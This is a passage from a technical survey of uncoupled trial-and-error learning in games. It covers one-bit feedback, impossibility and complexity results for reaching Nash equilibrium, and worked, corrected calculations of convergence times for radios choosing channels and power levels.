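Players who stop at the first success may use more resources than they need. Suppose a lone radio has ten power levels and succeeds at level 4 or above. With uniform draws, it is equally likely to end up at each level from 4 to 10, so the average final level is 7.

Perlaza and colleagues define an *efficient satisfaction equilibrium* as one where each player uses the action that takes the least effort among those with which it can succeed, given what the others do. Their learning rule is not designed to find one. A game can have satisfaction equilibria but no efficient one, because a player's switch to a lower-effort action may make another player fail. They prove that an efficient one exists in games where the players always succeed or fail together. A radio with data on its own power use can instead run the trial-and-error rule with a payoff like that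 of Rose and colleagues.

The simpler rule never settles when the players cannot all succeed. If three players share two channels, at most one can have a channel to itself. When one does, the other two redraw, and both avoid its channel only a quarter of the time. In the long run, one player succeeds in 75% of periods and nobody does in the other 25%, which is no better than if all three chose channels by coin toss every period. Under the trial-and-error rule with a low ε, one player succeeds in nearly every period, although it may be the same player for a long time.

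Perlaza and colleagues propose a weaker goal for such cases, in which players randomise and each succeeds with at least some minimum probability. If all three players choose by tossing a coin, each succeeds 25% of the time.

### Ties and hidden gains

One-bit feedback can hide an improvement. If a radio tries an action that raises its data rate from 20% to 80% of its requirement, it still receives a failure signal. Under the trial-and-error rule, a content radio would reject the better action because its payoff has not changed.

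Hiding a profitable move can also help the players. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose each player succeeds if its payoff is at least 0.4. A player gets at least 1/2 if the other cooperates and at most 1/3 if the other defects, so it succeeds exactly when the other cooperates. Since neither player can affect its own success, all four action profiles are Nash equilibria of the one-bit game, and Young's theorem doesn't determine which will occur.

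If the players instead keep their actions after success and redraw after failure, they end up cooperating permanently. After mutual defection, both redraw. A lone defector succeeds and keeps defecting, but the cooperator redraws and eventually defects too, so both fail again. The search stops only at mutual cooperation, which takes eight periods on average to reach from mutual defection. Either player could still gain by defecting, but neither does, because both are succeeding.

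The timing of the rounding also affects what players can learn. *Learning in Games with Quantized Payoff Observations* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and Bambos, 2022) compares learning from rounded payoffs with learning in a game whose payoffs are rounded from the start. In one of its examples, put in terms of the two-channel game, two players get 0.8 each if they choose different channels and 0.04 each if they collide. Rounding these payoffs to the nearest whole number gives the two-channel game.

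The players keep a score for each action, add the action's latest average payoff to it every period, and choose actions with higher scores more often. Suppose player 1 starts on channel 1 with probability 0.6 and player 2 with probability 0.4. Player 1's average payoff is then 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.496 on channel 1 and 0.344 on channel 2. If the players see only rounded averages, both players see 0 for both channels and never change their probabilities. If the payoffs are rounded before averaging, player 1 sees 0.6 for channel 1 and 0.4 for channel 2. It moves towards channel 1 while player 2 moves towards channel 2, and they converge to an equilibrium.

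A player that receives one accurate bit about each period's result is in the second situation. It would be in the first if its receiver averaged the signal over many periods and then reported a single bit.

Lotidis and colleagues also prove a guarantee for players who see only a rounded version of their payoff each period. Let d* be the smallest loss that any player would suffer by deviating alone from a strict equilibrium. If the spacing between rounded values is less than d*/3, players who start close enough to the equilibrium converge to it with a probability as close to one as desired. In the example, d* is 0.76, so the spacing must be below about 0.25. Rounding to whole numbers falls outside this guarantee, even though it preserves the equilibria. Rounding can also remove all the information. If the two payoffs are 99.1 and 100.9 and players see them rounded to the nearest even number,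 they always see 100 and cannot learn anything, whatever rule they use.

### Sharing the bits

Players could also see one another's bits, as in the 2026 rule from the previous section. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025) gives a simpler version for a stage game that stays the same. The players try actions at random for a fixed number of periods. In each period, a player whose payoff u exceeds its requirement signals 1 with probability q^(1−u), where q is between 0 and 1, and in all other cases a player signals 0. Each player counts how often everyone signaled 1 when it played each of its actions, then commits to the action with the highest count.

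If one acceptable action profile has a higher total payoff than all others and q is low enough, the expected total shortfall from that profile grows at most logarithmically with the number of periods. The search may have to be long, because unanimous signals are rare when q is low. Kiremitci and colleagues prove a similar bound for the 2026 rule.

Shared bits would also remove the blocking problem for players who see only success or failure. If all players redraw their actions uniformly at random until everyone reports success, they eventually reach a satisfaction equilibrium in any finite game that has one. Radios A, B and C would need four draws on average, since two of their eight action profiles are solutions. But the wait can become very long with more players, because those who succeeded must redraw whenever anyone fails.

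## Proofs of what rules with this little information cannot guarantee

Young's theorem allows players to keep leaving equilibrium, requires games with three or more players to be interdependent, and gives no bound on how long players take to reach equilibrium. No other completely uncoupled rule can do much better in general. No such rule can guarantee that players settle permanently at a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one, and none can work without some condition on payoffs. In the worst games, the number of periods any such rule needs grows exponentially with the number of players.

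### Smooth adjustment without chance

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who adjust their mixed strategies continuously and without randomness. Player i's strategy xᵢ changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x lists everyone's current strategies. The rule is uncoupled, since Fᵢ uses no payoff function but player i's own. F must be smooth, must not change over time, and must make the equilibrium stable in the sense that small displacements die out exponentially. No rule of this kind converges to equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium.

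One of these proofs uses a game by James Jordan in which three players sit in a circle and each has two actions. A player gets 1 if it chooses differently from the next player and 0 otherwise. At the only equilibrium, all three players choose each action with probability 0.5. Suppose player 3 gets about 1.04 instead of 1 for one of the two ways of differing from player 1. At the new equilibrium, player 1 chooses its first action with probability 0.51, and the others still choose each action with probability 0.5.

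A rule that converges must leave player 1 at rest at the new equilibrium. Player 1's payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at 0.51 in the original game when the others are at 0.5. By the same reasoning, no player in the original game corrects a small deviation of its own, so ∂Fᵢ/∂xᵢ = 0 at the equilibrium for each player. These three derivatives form the diagonal of the matrix that describes how small displacements develop, so the matrix's eigenvalues sum to zero. The equilibrium therefore cannot be stable, because stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part.

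The trial-and-error rule is outside this class because it uses randomness and stores moods and benchmarks. Young's theorem also gives no guarantee for Jordan's game, which has no pure equilibrium.

### Players who see one another's actions

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, consider uncoupled rules that can randomize but cannot depend on the date. They require that the players settle permanently at a pure equilibrium, with probability one, in every game that has such an equilibrium.

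If players recall only the last period, these rules cannot guarantee that play settles at an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell's example reorders the rows and columns of the three-by-three game from the previous section, whose only equilibrium is Top–Left. A player already making a best reply must stay where it is, because the other player's payoffs might make the current profile the only equilibrium, and play could not settle there if the player sometimes moved. So only a player that is not making a best reply can move, and as with Perlaza and colleagues' rule, play never reaches Top–Left from any other profile.

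This example depends on ties. In two-player games where every best reply is unique, players with one period of recall can reach a pure equilibrium by repeating an action if it was a best reply and otherwise choosing one at random. With three players, unique best replies are not enough. Hart and Mas-Colell give a game whose only pure equilibrium is for all three players to choose γ, which gives each of them 6. If the players start with a suitable combination of the other two actions, only one of them has a reason to change action at any time. That player may try γ, but the other two are then still making best replies and don't change, so no more than one player ever chooses γ at a time.

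Two periods of recall are enough for all games with a pure equilibrium. If all players have just repeated their actions and a player's own action is a best reply, that player repeats it again. Otherwise, the player draws an action uniformly at random. A repeated profile is therefore certain to continue only if every player's action is a best reply. In the three-by-three game, the players take about 100 periods on average to choose Top–Left twice in a row, after which they keep playing it.

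A player with one-bit feedback could carry out part of this test in that game, because any action that succeeds there is a best reply. But the player cannot see whether the other player has repeated an action.

For mixed equilibria, the kind of memory matters as well as its length. Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who recall only a fixed number of recent periods, however large, cannot guarantee that their choice probabilities will get close to an equilibrium and stay there. When players randomise, every short run of actions eventually occurs by chance, including one that would call for different behaviour if the other players had different payoffs. Players with a finite number of internal states can avoid this problem by recording that they have finished searching and ignoring later coincidences.

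### Why players who see only their own payoffs cannot settle

In *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, Babichenko (2012) proves that no completely uncoupled rule makes play settle permanently at a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in almost all games that have such equilibria.

A player who cannot see others also cannot tell whether it has any opponents, and this is enough to show why the result holds. Take the following game:

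| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| B | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Its pure equilibria are A–B and B–A. The comparison is with a game with only one player, who gets 3 from A and 1 from B. A rule that always settles must make this player settle on A. Therefore, there must be some finite sequence of actions that the player follows with positive probability p and, after following it, a positive probability q that the player plays A forever.

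Two players in the table's game may both follow this sequence by chance. As long as they choose the same action in every period, each gets 3 from A and 1 from B, like the lone player. Each then plays A forever with the same probability q. So with probability at least p²q², they stay at A–A permanently, although either would get 4 by switching alone.

The rule fails in a non-negligible set of two-player games, not only in this example, where the players' payoffs match exactly and there are no small differences for a rule to exploit. There are only countably many finite sequences of actions, so at least one sequence must work for a non-negligible set of the lone player's possible payoffs. The rule fails when both players' payoffs for A–A and B–B come from this set.

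The argument fails if players know how many of them there are, because they would no longer behave as if they were alone. It also fails if each player has a number, since player 2 then knows that there is a player 1. Talebi reports that Babichenko proves that, with either piece of information, some rule that otherwise uses only a player's own actions and payoffs settles at a pure equilibrium in all *generic* games, which are those without special coincidences among payoffs.

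### How Young's theorem avoids the contradiction

Young's theorem covers almost all games with a pure equilibrium and uses the same information, but it guarantees only that players spend a share 1 − δ of their time at equilibrium. Under the trial-and-error rule, the probability q in the argument above is zero, because a content player eventually experiments and so doesn't play A forever. The probability that it goes t periods without experimenting is (1 − ε)ᵗ, which tends to zero as t grows. If two players become content at A–A, one of them eventually tries B alone, gets a payoff of 4 and adopts B.

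Players keep running the same experiments at A–B and B–A, so play never settles there either. Hart and Mas-Colell had already remarked in 2006 that players who see only their own payoffs would need to experiment even at apparent equilibria, and that the most one could hope for from a rule that does not change over time was some form of convergence in probability.

In *Completely Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2010), an earlier version of the work, Babichenko relaxes the requirement slightly, asking only that the share of periods at a pure equilibrium tend to one. He shows that no completely uncoupled rule with finite memory achieves this in almost all games. If a process with finitely many states keeps returning to a state outside equilibrium, it spends a fixed positive share of its time there. The share at equilibrium can therefore tend to one only if the players eventually stop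 leaving. Neither of Babichenko's results covers a player who uses a clock to experiment less and less often without ever stopping.

Players can also settle if they know when they have nothing left to gain. Under Perlaza and colleagues' rule, a player stops searching after a success because no result is better. Under other rules, players settle permanently by using known bounds on payoffs, which Babichenko's players lack.

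### Why some condition on payoffs is necessary

The trial-and-error rule can fail in Young's game with a third player whose payoff never changes. The other two players have an equilibrium when player 3 chooses B, but not when player 3 chooses A.

No other completely uncoupled rule can handle this problem in general. In a second game, the roles of A and B are swapped, so the equilibrium exists only when player 3 chooses A. Player 3 gets the same constant payoff in both games, so it must behave the same way in both. If it spent more than half its time on B, it would spend less than half on A. No rule can therefore guarantee equilibrium play more than half the time in both games. If player 3 had k actions, with a separate game for each, the limit would be 1/k.

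Telling player 3 how many players there are would not help, since it would still not know which game it was in. This agrees with Babichenko's results as Talebi lists them:

| What a completely uncoupled rule should achieve | In all generic games | In all games |
|---|---|---|
| A pure equilibrium in every period from some point on | Impossible, unless players know their number n or have an index | Impossible, even with this knowledge |
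| A pure equilibrium at least 1 − δ of the time | Possible | Possible for two players, but not in general |
| An approximate equilibrium from some point on | Possible | Impossible with finite memory |
| An approximate equilibrium at least 1 − δ of the time | Possible | Possible |

The two pure-equilibrium rows concern games that have a pure equilibrium. At an *approximate equilibrium*, which may involve mixed strategies, no player can gain more than a small margin η by changing its strategy alone. Players can stay at one permanently and keep experimenting, because the experiments can be part of their mixed strategies. In the two-channel game, suppose each player uses its own channel with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. Each succeeds 98.02% of the time and could raise this to 99% by always using its own channel, so the players are at an approximate equilibrium for any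 η of at least 0.0098.

### Counting the bits that players must exchange

Hart and Mansour (2010), in *How long to equilibrium?*, ask how many periods players need to reach equilibrium if each initially knows only its own payoff function. They assume that players see one another's actions and communicate only through them. If each of n players has two actions, together they transmit at most n bits per period. The number of periods is therefore at least the number of bits they need to reach equilibrium, divided by n.

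The main argument, which appears in a conference version, *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (2007), uses a standard problem from computer science. Two people each have a list of items from the same catalogue and want to know whether their lists share an item. In the worst case, any deterministic method requires them to exchange as many bits as there are items in the catalogue.

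Hart and Mansour turn this problem into a game by taking the 2ⁿ action profiles as the catalogue. They divide the players into two halves and give each half one of the lists. If the current profile is on a half's list, every player in that half gets 2. Otherwise, two of them play matching pennies, where one gets 1 if their actions match and the other gets 1 if they differ, and the rest get 0. A profile on both lists is an equilibrium because everyone gets the highest possible payoff. At any other profile, at least one half is playing matching pennies, and the loser can gain by switching actions. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the two lists share an item.

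Players who always find a pure equilibrium, or establish that there is none, must therefore exchange at least 2ⁿ bits in the worst case. This takes at least 2ⁿ/n periods, which is about 52,000 for 20 players and 36 million for 30. At one period a day, 30 commuters would need about 98,000 years. Hart and Mansour state that similar results hold for procedures that use chance.

The trial-and-error rule never declares that a game has no equilibrium, but considering only games that have one does not avoid the bound. Hart and Mansour prove that the number of bits still grows at least in proportion to 2^(n/2) in games where every series of improving moves ends at a pure equilibrium. Their construction for this result gives some players four actions.

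The lower bounds also hold, up to a factor of two, for trial-and-error players, who need not recognise an equilibrium. Talebi describes a procedure in which players choose actions at random in odd periods and vote in even periods. Each player votes by playing its first action if its last choice was a best reply and its second action if not, and all stop searching once everyone votes with their first action. Adding such votes to any rule lets players recognise an equilibrium but doubles the time the rule takes. Players must know their own payoff functions to vote, but a lower bound for players with this knowledge also applies to players without it.

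Hart and Mansour show that the number of bits needed for a *correlated equilibrium* grows only polynomially with n and the length of the payoff numbers, so the size of the payoff tables is not what makes the task hard. In a correlated equilibrium, a common random device recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring its recommendation. In the two-channel game, one coin toss could decide which player gets channel 1. Hart and Mas-Colell joked in 2003 that coordination obeys a conservation law and must be present either in the type of equilibrium or in the way players reach it.

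According to *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), the number of bits players must communicate is within a logarithmic factor of the number of periods the fastest uncoupled rule needs, so lower bounds on communication also give nearly the same lower bounds on time. The fastest rule may be quite artificial, however. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) notes that it is easy to invent fast uncoupled rules that do not plausibly describe how people behave.

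### Counting payoff queries

Hart and Mansour's method did not cover approximate equilibria. Every finite game has an approximate equilibrium, which may have a short description even if the exact equilibrium does not. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko, 2013) counts queries instead. In each query, an algorithm names an action profile and learns every player's payoff there, and it repeats this until it can name an approximate equilibrium. The paper requires every action that a player uses with positive probability to have a payoff within a small margin of the best available.

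Babichenko proves that, for games in which n players have two actions each, there is a fixed margin at which every algorithm, even a randomized one, needs at least 2^(cn) queries in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. A completely uncoupled rule produces only one new set of payoffs per period, so a computer could simulate it with one query per period. The lower bound on queries is therefore also a lower bound on the number of periods.

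The hard games are built around a *fixed point* of a function f, which is a list of numbers x such that f(x) = x. One group of players gets higher payoffs the closer its numbers are to those chosen by a second group. The second group gets higher payoffs the closer its numbers are to f applied to the first group's numbers. At an approximate equilibrium, the players have therefore nearly found a fixed point. Babichenko uses functions whose fixed point lies at the end of a winding path through the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and shows that any algorithm needs an exponential number of queries to find the end reliably.

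Babichenko's theorem establishes exponential growth in the number of players, but gives no useful estimate for a game of ordinary size. He calls its constants poor. For two actions per player, c is 1/22,170 and the margin is one fourteen-millionth of the payoff range. With 1,000 players, 2^(cn) is only about 1.03, and it reaches a million only at around 440,000 players.

### Games that are easier than the worst case

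The hard games have payoff tables with no simple pattern. Babichenko notes that his bound cannot hold for games with a short description, because Goldberg and Roth found an algorithm that computes approximate equilibria using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the length of the description and the numbers of players and actions. City traffic has a short description if each driver's delay depends only on how many others use the same roads. *Logarithmic Query Complexity for Approximate Nash Computation in Large Games* (2016) shows that the number of queries needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n in games where any one player has little effect on anyone else's payoff.

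These results do not show that trial-and-error learning is fast in such games. The algorithms choose which profiles to query, but completely uncoupled players cannot agree on a profile to try next. Goldberg and Roth's algorithm also needs a lot of computation between queries.

In potential games, one function Φ tracks each player's gain from being the only one to switch actions. Maddux and colleagues proved in 2024 that log-linear learning, a rule players could follow, gets close to the profile with the highest potential in finite time in general potential games. Their bound on the time needed grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially or applied only to potential games with additional structure.

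The coordination game used earlier to compare risk dominance with total payoff shows where polynomial growth comes from. Its potential is 30 at A–A, 20 at B–B and 0 elsewhere. To spend 99% of their time at A–A, players need a responsiveness β of about 0.46. If they start at B–B, they can leave only when the player choosing that round accepts a loss of 20, which happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(20β)), or about one in 9,800. The other player must then choose before the first one switches back, so the players stay near B–B for about 20,000 rounds on average. To spend 99.9% of their time at A–A, they need a β of about 0.69, and the wait rises to about 2 million rounds, so cutting the share of time spent away from A–A to a tenth makes the wait about a hundred times as long.

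With n players and m actions each, setting β to ln(mⁿ/δ)/Δ is enough to keep the long-run share of time spent away from the best profile below δ, where Δ is the difference between the highest and second-highest potential. The wait at a worse equilibrium grows exponentially with β, so an estimate of the wait based on this β can grow exponentially with n.

Log-linear learning also requires more information than the trial-and-error rule, because the player whose turn it is sees the payoff each of its actions would give. Maddux and colleagues prove a similar time bound for a variant that needs much less payoff information per round, and show that the guarantee still holds when the payoffs contain small errors. But this variant still has the other players keep their actions fixed while one player compares its options, whereas under the trial-and-error rule they may experiment at the same time.

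## Calculations of the time to reach equilibrium and the share of time spent there

The exponential lower bounds apply to the hardest games. An engineer with a few radios and a handful of channels needs an estimate of the waiting time in that particular game. Rose and colleagues calculated one for transmitters that learn from a single bit of feedback. Some of their formulas contain errors, but the errors are easy to trace, and the corrected calculation shows that a low experimentation rate lengthens the wait for equilibrium but increases the share of time spent there.

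### The one-bit power-control game

In this game, n transmitter-receiver pairs share C channels, and each transmitter also picks one of Q power levels between 0 and P. Reception at receiver i depends on the ratio of the wanted signal to everything else on the channel:

SINRᵢ = pᵢgᵢᵢ / (σ² + Σ pⱼgᵢⱼ).

Here pᵢ is the power of transmitter i, gᵢⱼ is the fraction of transmitter j's power that reaches receiver i, and σ² is background noise. The sum covers the other transmitters on the same channel. Player i succeeds if the ratio exceeds a threshold Γ. The fractions gᵢⱼ stay fixed throughout the game.

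The receiver can obtain its success bit by estimating the ratio or, as *Channel and power allocation algorithms for ad hoc clustered networks* proposes, by running a checksum that detects whether the message arrived intact. From the bit s and its own power p, the transmitter computes the same payoff as before:

u = [(P − p)/P + βs] / (1 + β).

A single radio prefers success at full power to silence only if the weight β is above 1, because the two payoffs are β/(1 + β) and 1/(1 + β). Rose and colleagues require the stronger condition β > n, under which an outcome with more successes always has a higher sum of payoffs, however much power it uses. This is because, apart from the common factor 1/(1 + β), one more success adds β to the sum, while all possible power savings together add at most n.

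A smaller β can reverse this order. Suppose three radios have two equilibria. In the first, one radio succeeds at almost no power and the other two are silent. In the second, two radios succeed at full power and the third is silent. At β = 1.5, the first equilibrium has the higher total, about 4.5 against 4. At β = 4, the second does, with about 9 against 7.

The total matters because the radios use log-linear trial and error learning, which tends to select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Rose and colleagues choose G(Δu) = 0.2 − 0.2Δu for content players and F(u) = (0.2 − 0.2u)/n for discontent ones. They state, without including proofs, that the radios then spend most of their time at an equilibrium with the most successes of any equilibrium. If all radios can succeed together, and some arrangement that achieves this with the least total power is an equilibrium, the radios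 find such an arrangement.

Rose and colleagues omit the second condition from a corollary about networks with C ≥ n in which every radio could succeed alone on every channel. Two radios with the following power needs are a counterexample to it.

| | Alone on channel 1 | Alone on channel 2 | Sharing channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio 1 needs | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Radio 2 needs | 7 | 1 | Fails at any power |

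Suppose both radios also fail if they share channel 1. The lowest total power at which both succeed is 5, with radio 1 on channel 1 and radio 2 on channel 2. But radio 1 can then use less power by moving to channel 2, where its interference makes radio 2 fail. The only equilibrium has radio 1 on channel 2 and radio 2 on channel 1, for a total power of 8. This gap between the equilibrium and the lowest total power cannot arise if all channels are alike, as they are in the model behind the time calculations.

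### A silent radio

The game is never interdependent, though Rose and colleagues assume it is, on the grounds that no radio link is physically isolated from the others. Zero is one of the power levels, and a transmitter at zero power fails whatever the others do. Its payoff is then always 1/(1 + β), and the other players together cannot change it.

Whether this matters depends on how many channels are available. Taupin and colleagues explain that the condition is included because, without it, a player might settle on an action that harms others who have no way to make it change. A silent radio doesn't harm others, so the only danger is that it stays silent when it could succeed.

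When the channels are alike and C ≥ n, the proof that equilibrium play prevails works without interdependence, because discontent never has to spread. A radio gets its best possible payoff when it is alone on a channel at the lowest power that works. Any radio that gets less can reach this payoff through one experiment, either by moving to an empty channel or, if it already has a channel to itself, by changing its power. Neither move lowers another radio's payoff, so after at most n such experiments every radio has its best possible payoff and the radios are at equilibrium.

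Suppose instead that channels are scarce, so that two radios share one channel, and the first succeeds while the second, unable to get through, stays silent. The first radio cannot make the second discontent. Pradelski and Young's proof that the best equilibrium is favoured requires that two experiments can lead to a state in which everyone is discontent, which is impossible here. Equilibrium selection might still work in such networks, but their theorem does not establish it.

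### From 33 trillion states to six

With four radios, five channels and eight power levels, each radio has 4 moods, 40 actions and up to 15 different payoffs. The full Markov chain therefore has up to 2,400⁴ states, or about 33 trillion. Rose and colleagues replace it with a chain of n + 2 states for n radios, or six here.

A player is *misplaced* if its benchmark action is not its best one. The small chain has one state for equilibrium, one for each number of misplaced players from 1 to n, and one in which a player is discontent. To calculate its transition probabilities, Rose and colleagues assume that there are more channels than players and that all channels are alike. Each transmitter reaches its own receiver with a gain of 1 and any other receiver with a gain of 1/2.

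They also leave out the time that players spend watchful or hopeful, and the chance that two players are discontent at once. The first simplification is mild, because at ε = 0.02 some player's experiment disturbs another in about 4% of equilibrium periods, and the disturbed player is then watchful for one period. The second is riskier, because a discontent player's search can make another player discontent, and it becomes less accurate as the number of players grows.

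### Time to reach equilibrium

Suppose that k players are misplaced. The other n − k occupy one channel each, which leaves C − n + k channels. A misplaced player experiments with probability ε, picks one of these channels at the best power level with probability (C − n + k)/(CQ), and adopts it with probability ε^G. The chance per period that the number of misplaced players falls by one is therefore about

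k(C − n + k) ε^(1+G) / (CQ).

The expected time to reach equilibrium is the sum of the waits for k = n, n − 1, …, 1. Rose and colleagues do not print this sum but give bounds for it. With A = CQ / [(C − n) ε^(1+G)], the expected time lies between

A × [0.577 + ln(n(C − n)/C)] and A × [1 + ln(n(C − n + 1)/(C + 1))].

This example and later ones use n = 4, C = 5, Q = 8 and ε = 0.02, with G = 0 for simplicity, so that players adopt every improvement they try. A is then 2,000, and the bounds are about 710 and 2,580 periods. Adding up the waits gives a more exact answer. All figures for these settings are calculated from the printed formulas, not measured.

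| Misplaced players | Chance per period that one finds its best action | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.010 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 167 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 333 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The total is 1,600 periods. The last player accounts for more than 60% of it, because no other player is searching and only 2 of its 40 actions work.

The functions that Rose and colleagues use make the wait longer. Their G lies between 0 and 0.2, so at ε = 0.02 a player needs up to 2.2 attempts on average before it adopts an improvement. The total is then between about 1,600 and 3,500 periods. Their simulated radios took about 2,200.

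Rose and colleagues also calculate the shorter time needed to reach a satisfaction equilibrium, at which every radio gets through, whether or not it wastes power. If Q_S of the Q power levels are high enough to get through on an empty channel, each search has Q_S acceptable results per channel instead of one, and every wait is divided by Q_S. If half of the eight levels are high enough, Q_S is 4 and the expected time falls from 1,600 to 400 periods, with bounds of about 180 and 640. A stronger transmitter or a lower threshold raises Q_S and so shortens this time, but it doesn't speed up the search for the lowest power that succeeds.

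### Share of time at equilibrium

Let x be the probability per period that play leaves equilibrium, and R the average time it then takes to return. An equilibrium lasts 1/x periods on average, so the share of time spent there is

(1/x) / (1/x + R) = 1 / (1 + xR).

This share counts benchmark actions, not actual play.

A player becomes discontent if others disturb it in two successive periods. Each time, one of the n − 1 others has to experiment, pick this player's channel and use some power, which has a probability of about (n − 1)ε(Q − 1)/(CQ). Any of the n players can be the victim, so

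x = n × [(n − 1)ε(Q − 1)/(CQ)]².

In the example, x is 0.00044, and an equilibrium lasts about 2,270 periods.

The errors are in the return time R. A discontent player may find an empty channel or take over another player's. In the second case, the displaced player becomes discontent and may displace a third, and so on. Rose and colleagues list the probabilities that such a chain ends directly at equilibrium or with k players misplaced, and multiply each by a return time. The next table compares their figures for the example with corrected ones.

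| Misplaced players after the search | Printed probability | Corrected probability | Printed return time | Return time from adding up waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 3,560 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 3,120 | 1,330 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 2,540 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 1,730 | 1,600 |

The printed probabilities add up to 1.05, which leaves −0.05 for staying discontent, because some cases are counted twice. A discontent player draws one of the two available channels with probability 0.4. In one in eight of these draws, it also draws the best power level, which returns the group directly to equilibrium. These cases make up the 0.05 in the first row, but the 0.40 in the second row still includes them. For satisfaction equilibrium, the overlap is larger and the probabilities add up to 1.40.

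The printed return times also fall as more players have to find a new action, which is odd. In the formula behind them, k is the number of players already in place, but in the probabilities it is the number out of place. Each printed time is longer than the sum of the waits, so the result is still a valid but loose bound.

With the printed figures, R is at most about 3,120 periods and the share of time at equilibrium is at least 0.42. With the corrected figures, R is about 1,190 periods and the share is about 0.65. If four of the eight power levels are enough for success, the share of time at a satisfaction equilibrium is at least 0.74 with the printed figures and about 0.90 with the corrected ones.

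The same four researchers extended the model to clusters of radios in a 2014 journal article, *Self-Organization in Decentralized Networks*. Its formula for the return time also needed correction, because it gives an infinite result when there are exactly as many channels as players, even though nothing special happens to the radios in that case. *Performance Analysis of Trial and Error Algorithms* (Gaveau, Le Martret and Assaad, 2020) replaced the formula with a sum of waits that begins at the current state. With four channels in the example, the sum is about 2,280 periods.

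### Choosing the experimentation rate

Rose and colleagues remark that the share of time at equilibrium depends on 1/ε². That describes the length of an equilibrium, but the return time depends on ε too. Finding equilibrium takes a time of order ε^−(1+G), because each misplaced player must experiment once and accept the result. Leaving it has a probability of order ε², because it takes two experiments. The ratio of time lost to time at equilibrium is the product xR, which is of order

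ε² × ε^−(1+G) = ε^(1−G).

At G = 0, halving ε doubles the time to reach equilibrium and halves the time spent away from it afterwards. When G is close to its upper limit of 1/2, halving ε makes the time to reach equilibrium 2.8 times as long and reduces the time spent away from it by only 30%. A designer who knows that the game has a pure equilibrium should therefore keep G small. The main purpose of G is to weigh total payoff against the incentive to deviate in games without a pure equilibrium.

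Isolated experiments keep actual play out of equilibrium for a further share of the time, about nε, which shrinks at least as fast as the loss from breakdowns when ε falls. The following table includes both losses for the same four radios and G = 0.

| ε | Expected time to reach equilibrium | Average length of an equilibrium | Benchmark actions at equilibrium | Actual play at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
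| 0.02 | 1,600 | 2,270 | 65% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 3,200 | 9,070 | 79% | 76% |
| 0.005 | 6,400 | 36,300 | 88% | 87% |
| 0.002 | 16,000 | 227,000 | 95% | 94% |
| 0.001 | 32,000 | 907,000 | 97% | 97% |

If a period lasts a hundredth of a second, the radios find an equilibrium after 16 seconds at ε = 0.02 and after more than five minutes at ε = 0.001. Low rates make sense only if the network stays the same for much longer than the radios take to find an equilibrium. A radio that moves down the street changes the gains gᵢⱼ, which may change the equilibrium.

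The best rate ε thus depends on how long the game lasts. Over L periods, the radios lose about 32/ε periods before they first reach equilibrium and about 26εL periods in later breakdowns. The sum is smallest when the two losses are equal, at ε ≈ 1.1/√L. For 100,000 periods, the best rate is 0.0035 and the total loss is about 17%. For a million periods, they are 0.0011 and about 6%. Other values of G change the constant 1.1 and the size of the loss, but the best rate is still proportional to 1/√L.

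A designer can make this calculation, but the radios lack the information it requires: how many other radios there are, how many channels are free and how long conditions will last. The rule can run without this information, but its performance depends on a number that someone has to choose to suit the game.

### More players, power levels and channels

If there is always one more channel than there are players, the waits add up to nQ/ε at G = 0, so equilibrium takes only 2.5 times as long to find with ten players as with four. The time grows linearly, rather than exponentially as in the worst games, because a misplaced player can always improve its position without anyone else having to move first.

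Keeping the equilibrium is harder because more players mean more experiments, more players whom an experiment can harm, and a longer return to equilibrium. The ratio of time away from equilibrium to time at equilibrium grows roughly as n². With ten players, eleven channels and ε = 0.02, the benchmark actions are at equilibrium only about 14% of the time by the corrected formulas. Even that figure may be too high, because several players will often be discontent at once. To match the 65% of the four-player example, ε must fall to about 0.0017, and reaching equilibrium for the first time then takes about 48,000 periods.

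Rose and colleagues conclude that both more channels and more power levels slow the search, since each player has more actions to try. For power levels this is correct, because only one of them is best and the wait is proportional to Q. For channels it is not. The two settings they compare, three radios on four channels and four radios on five, differ in the number of radios as well. When n stays at 4, extra channels shorten the wait:

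| Channels | Expected time to reach equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2,280 |
| 5 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 1,360 |
| 8 | 1,160 |
| 10 | 1,070 |

Each new channel adds Q actions to the list, but it also adds one good action for every misplaced player. Gaveau and colleagues found the same effect in their own model and made the same objection to the 2014 article.

### A larger approximate chain

Gaveau and colleagues kept more detail in the learning rule and simplified the game instead. A player gets 1 if it is alone on its channel and 0 otherwise, and there are at least as many channels as players. The game does not include power, so the bit is the whole payoff. The equilibria are the profiles in which every player is on a different channel.

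A state consists of the players' moods, benchmarks and latest actions. There are 373,248 states for three players on three channels and about 10²⁹ for ten players on ten channels. Most of these states differ only in how the players and channels are labelled. If players 1 and 3 collide on channel 1 while player 2 is alone on channel 2, the group has the same prospects as when players 2 and 3 collide on channel 3 while player 1 is alone on channel 1. Gaveau and colleagues therefore record only how many players are on each occupied channel. Four players have five such patterns (4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1), and ten players have 42.

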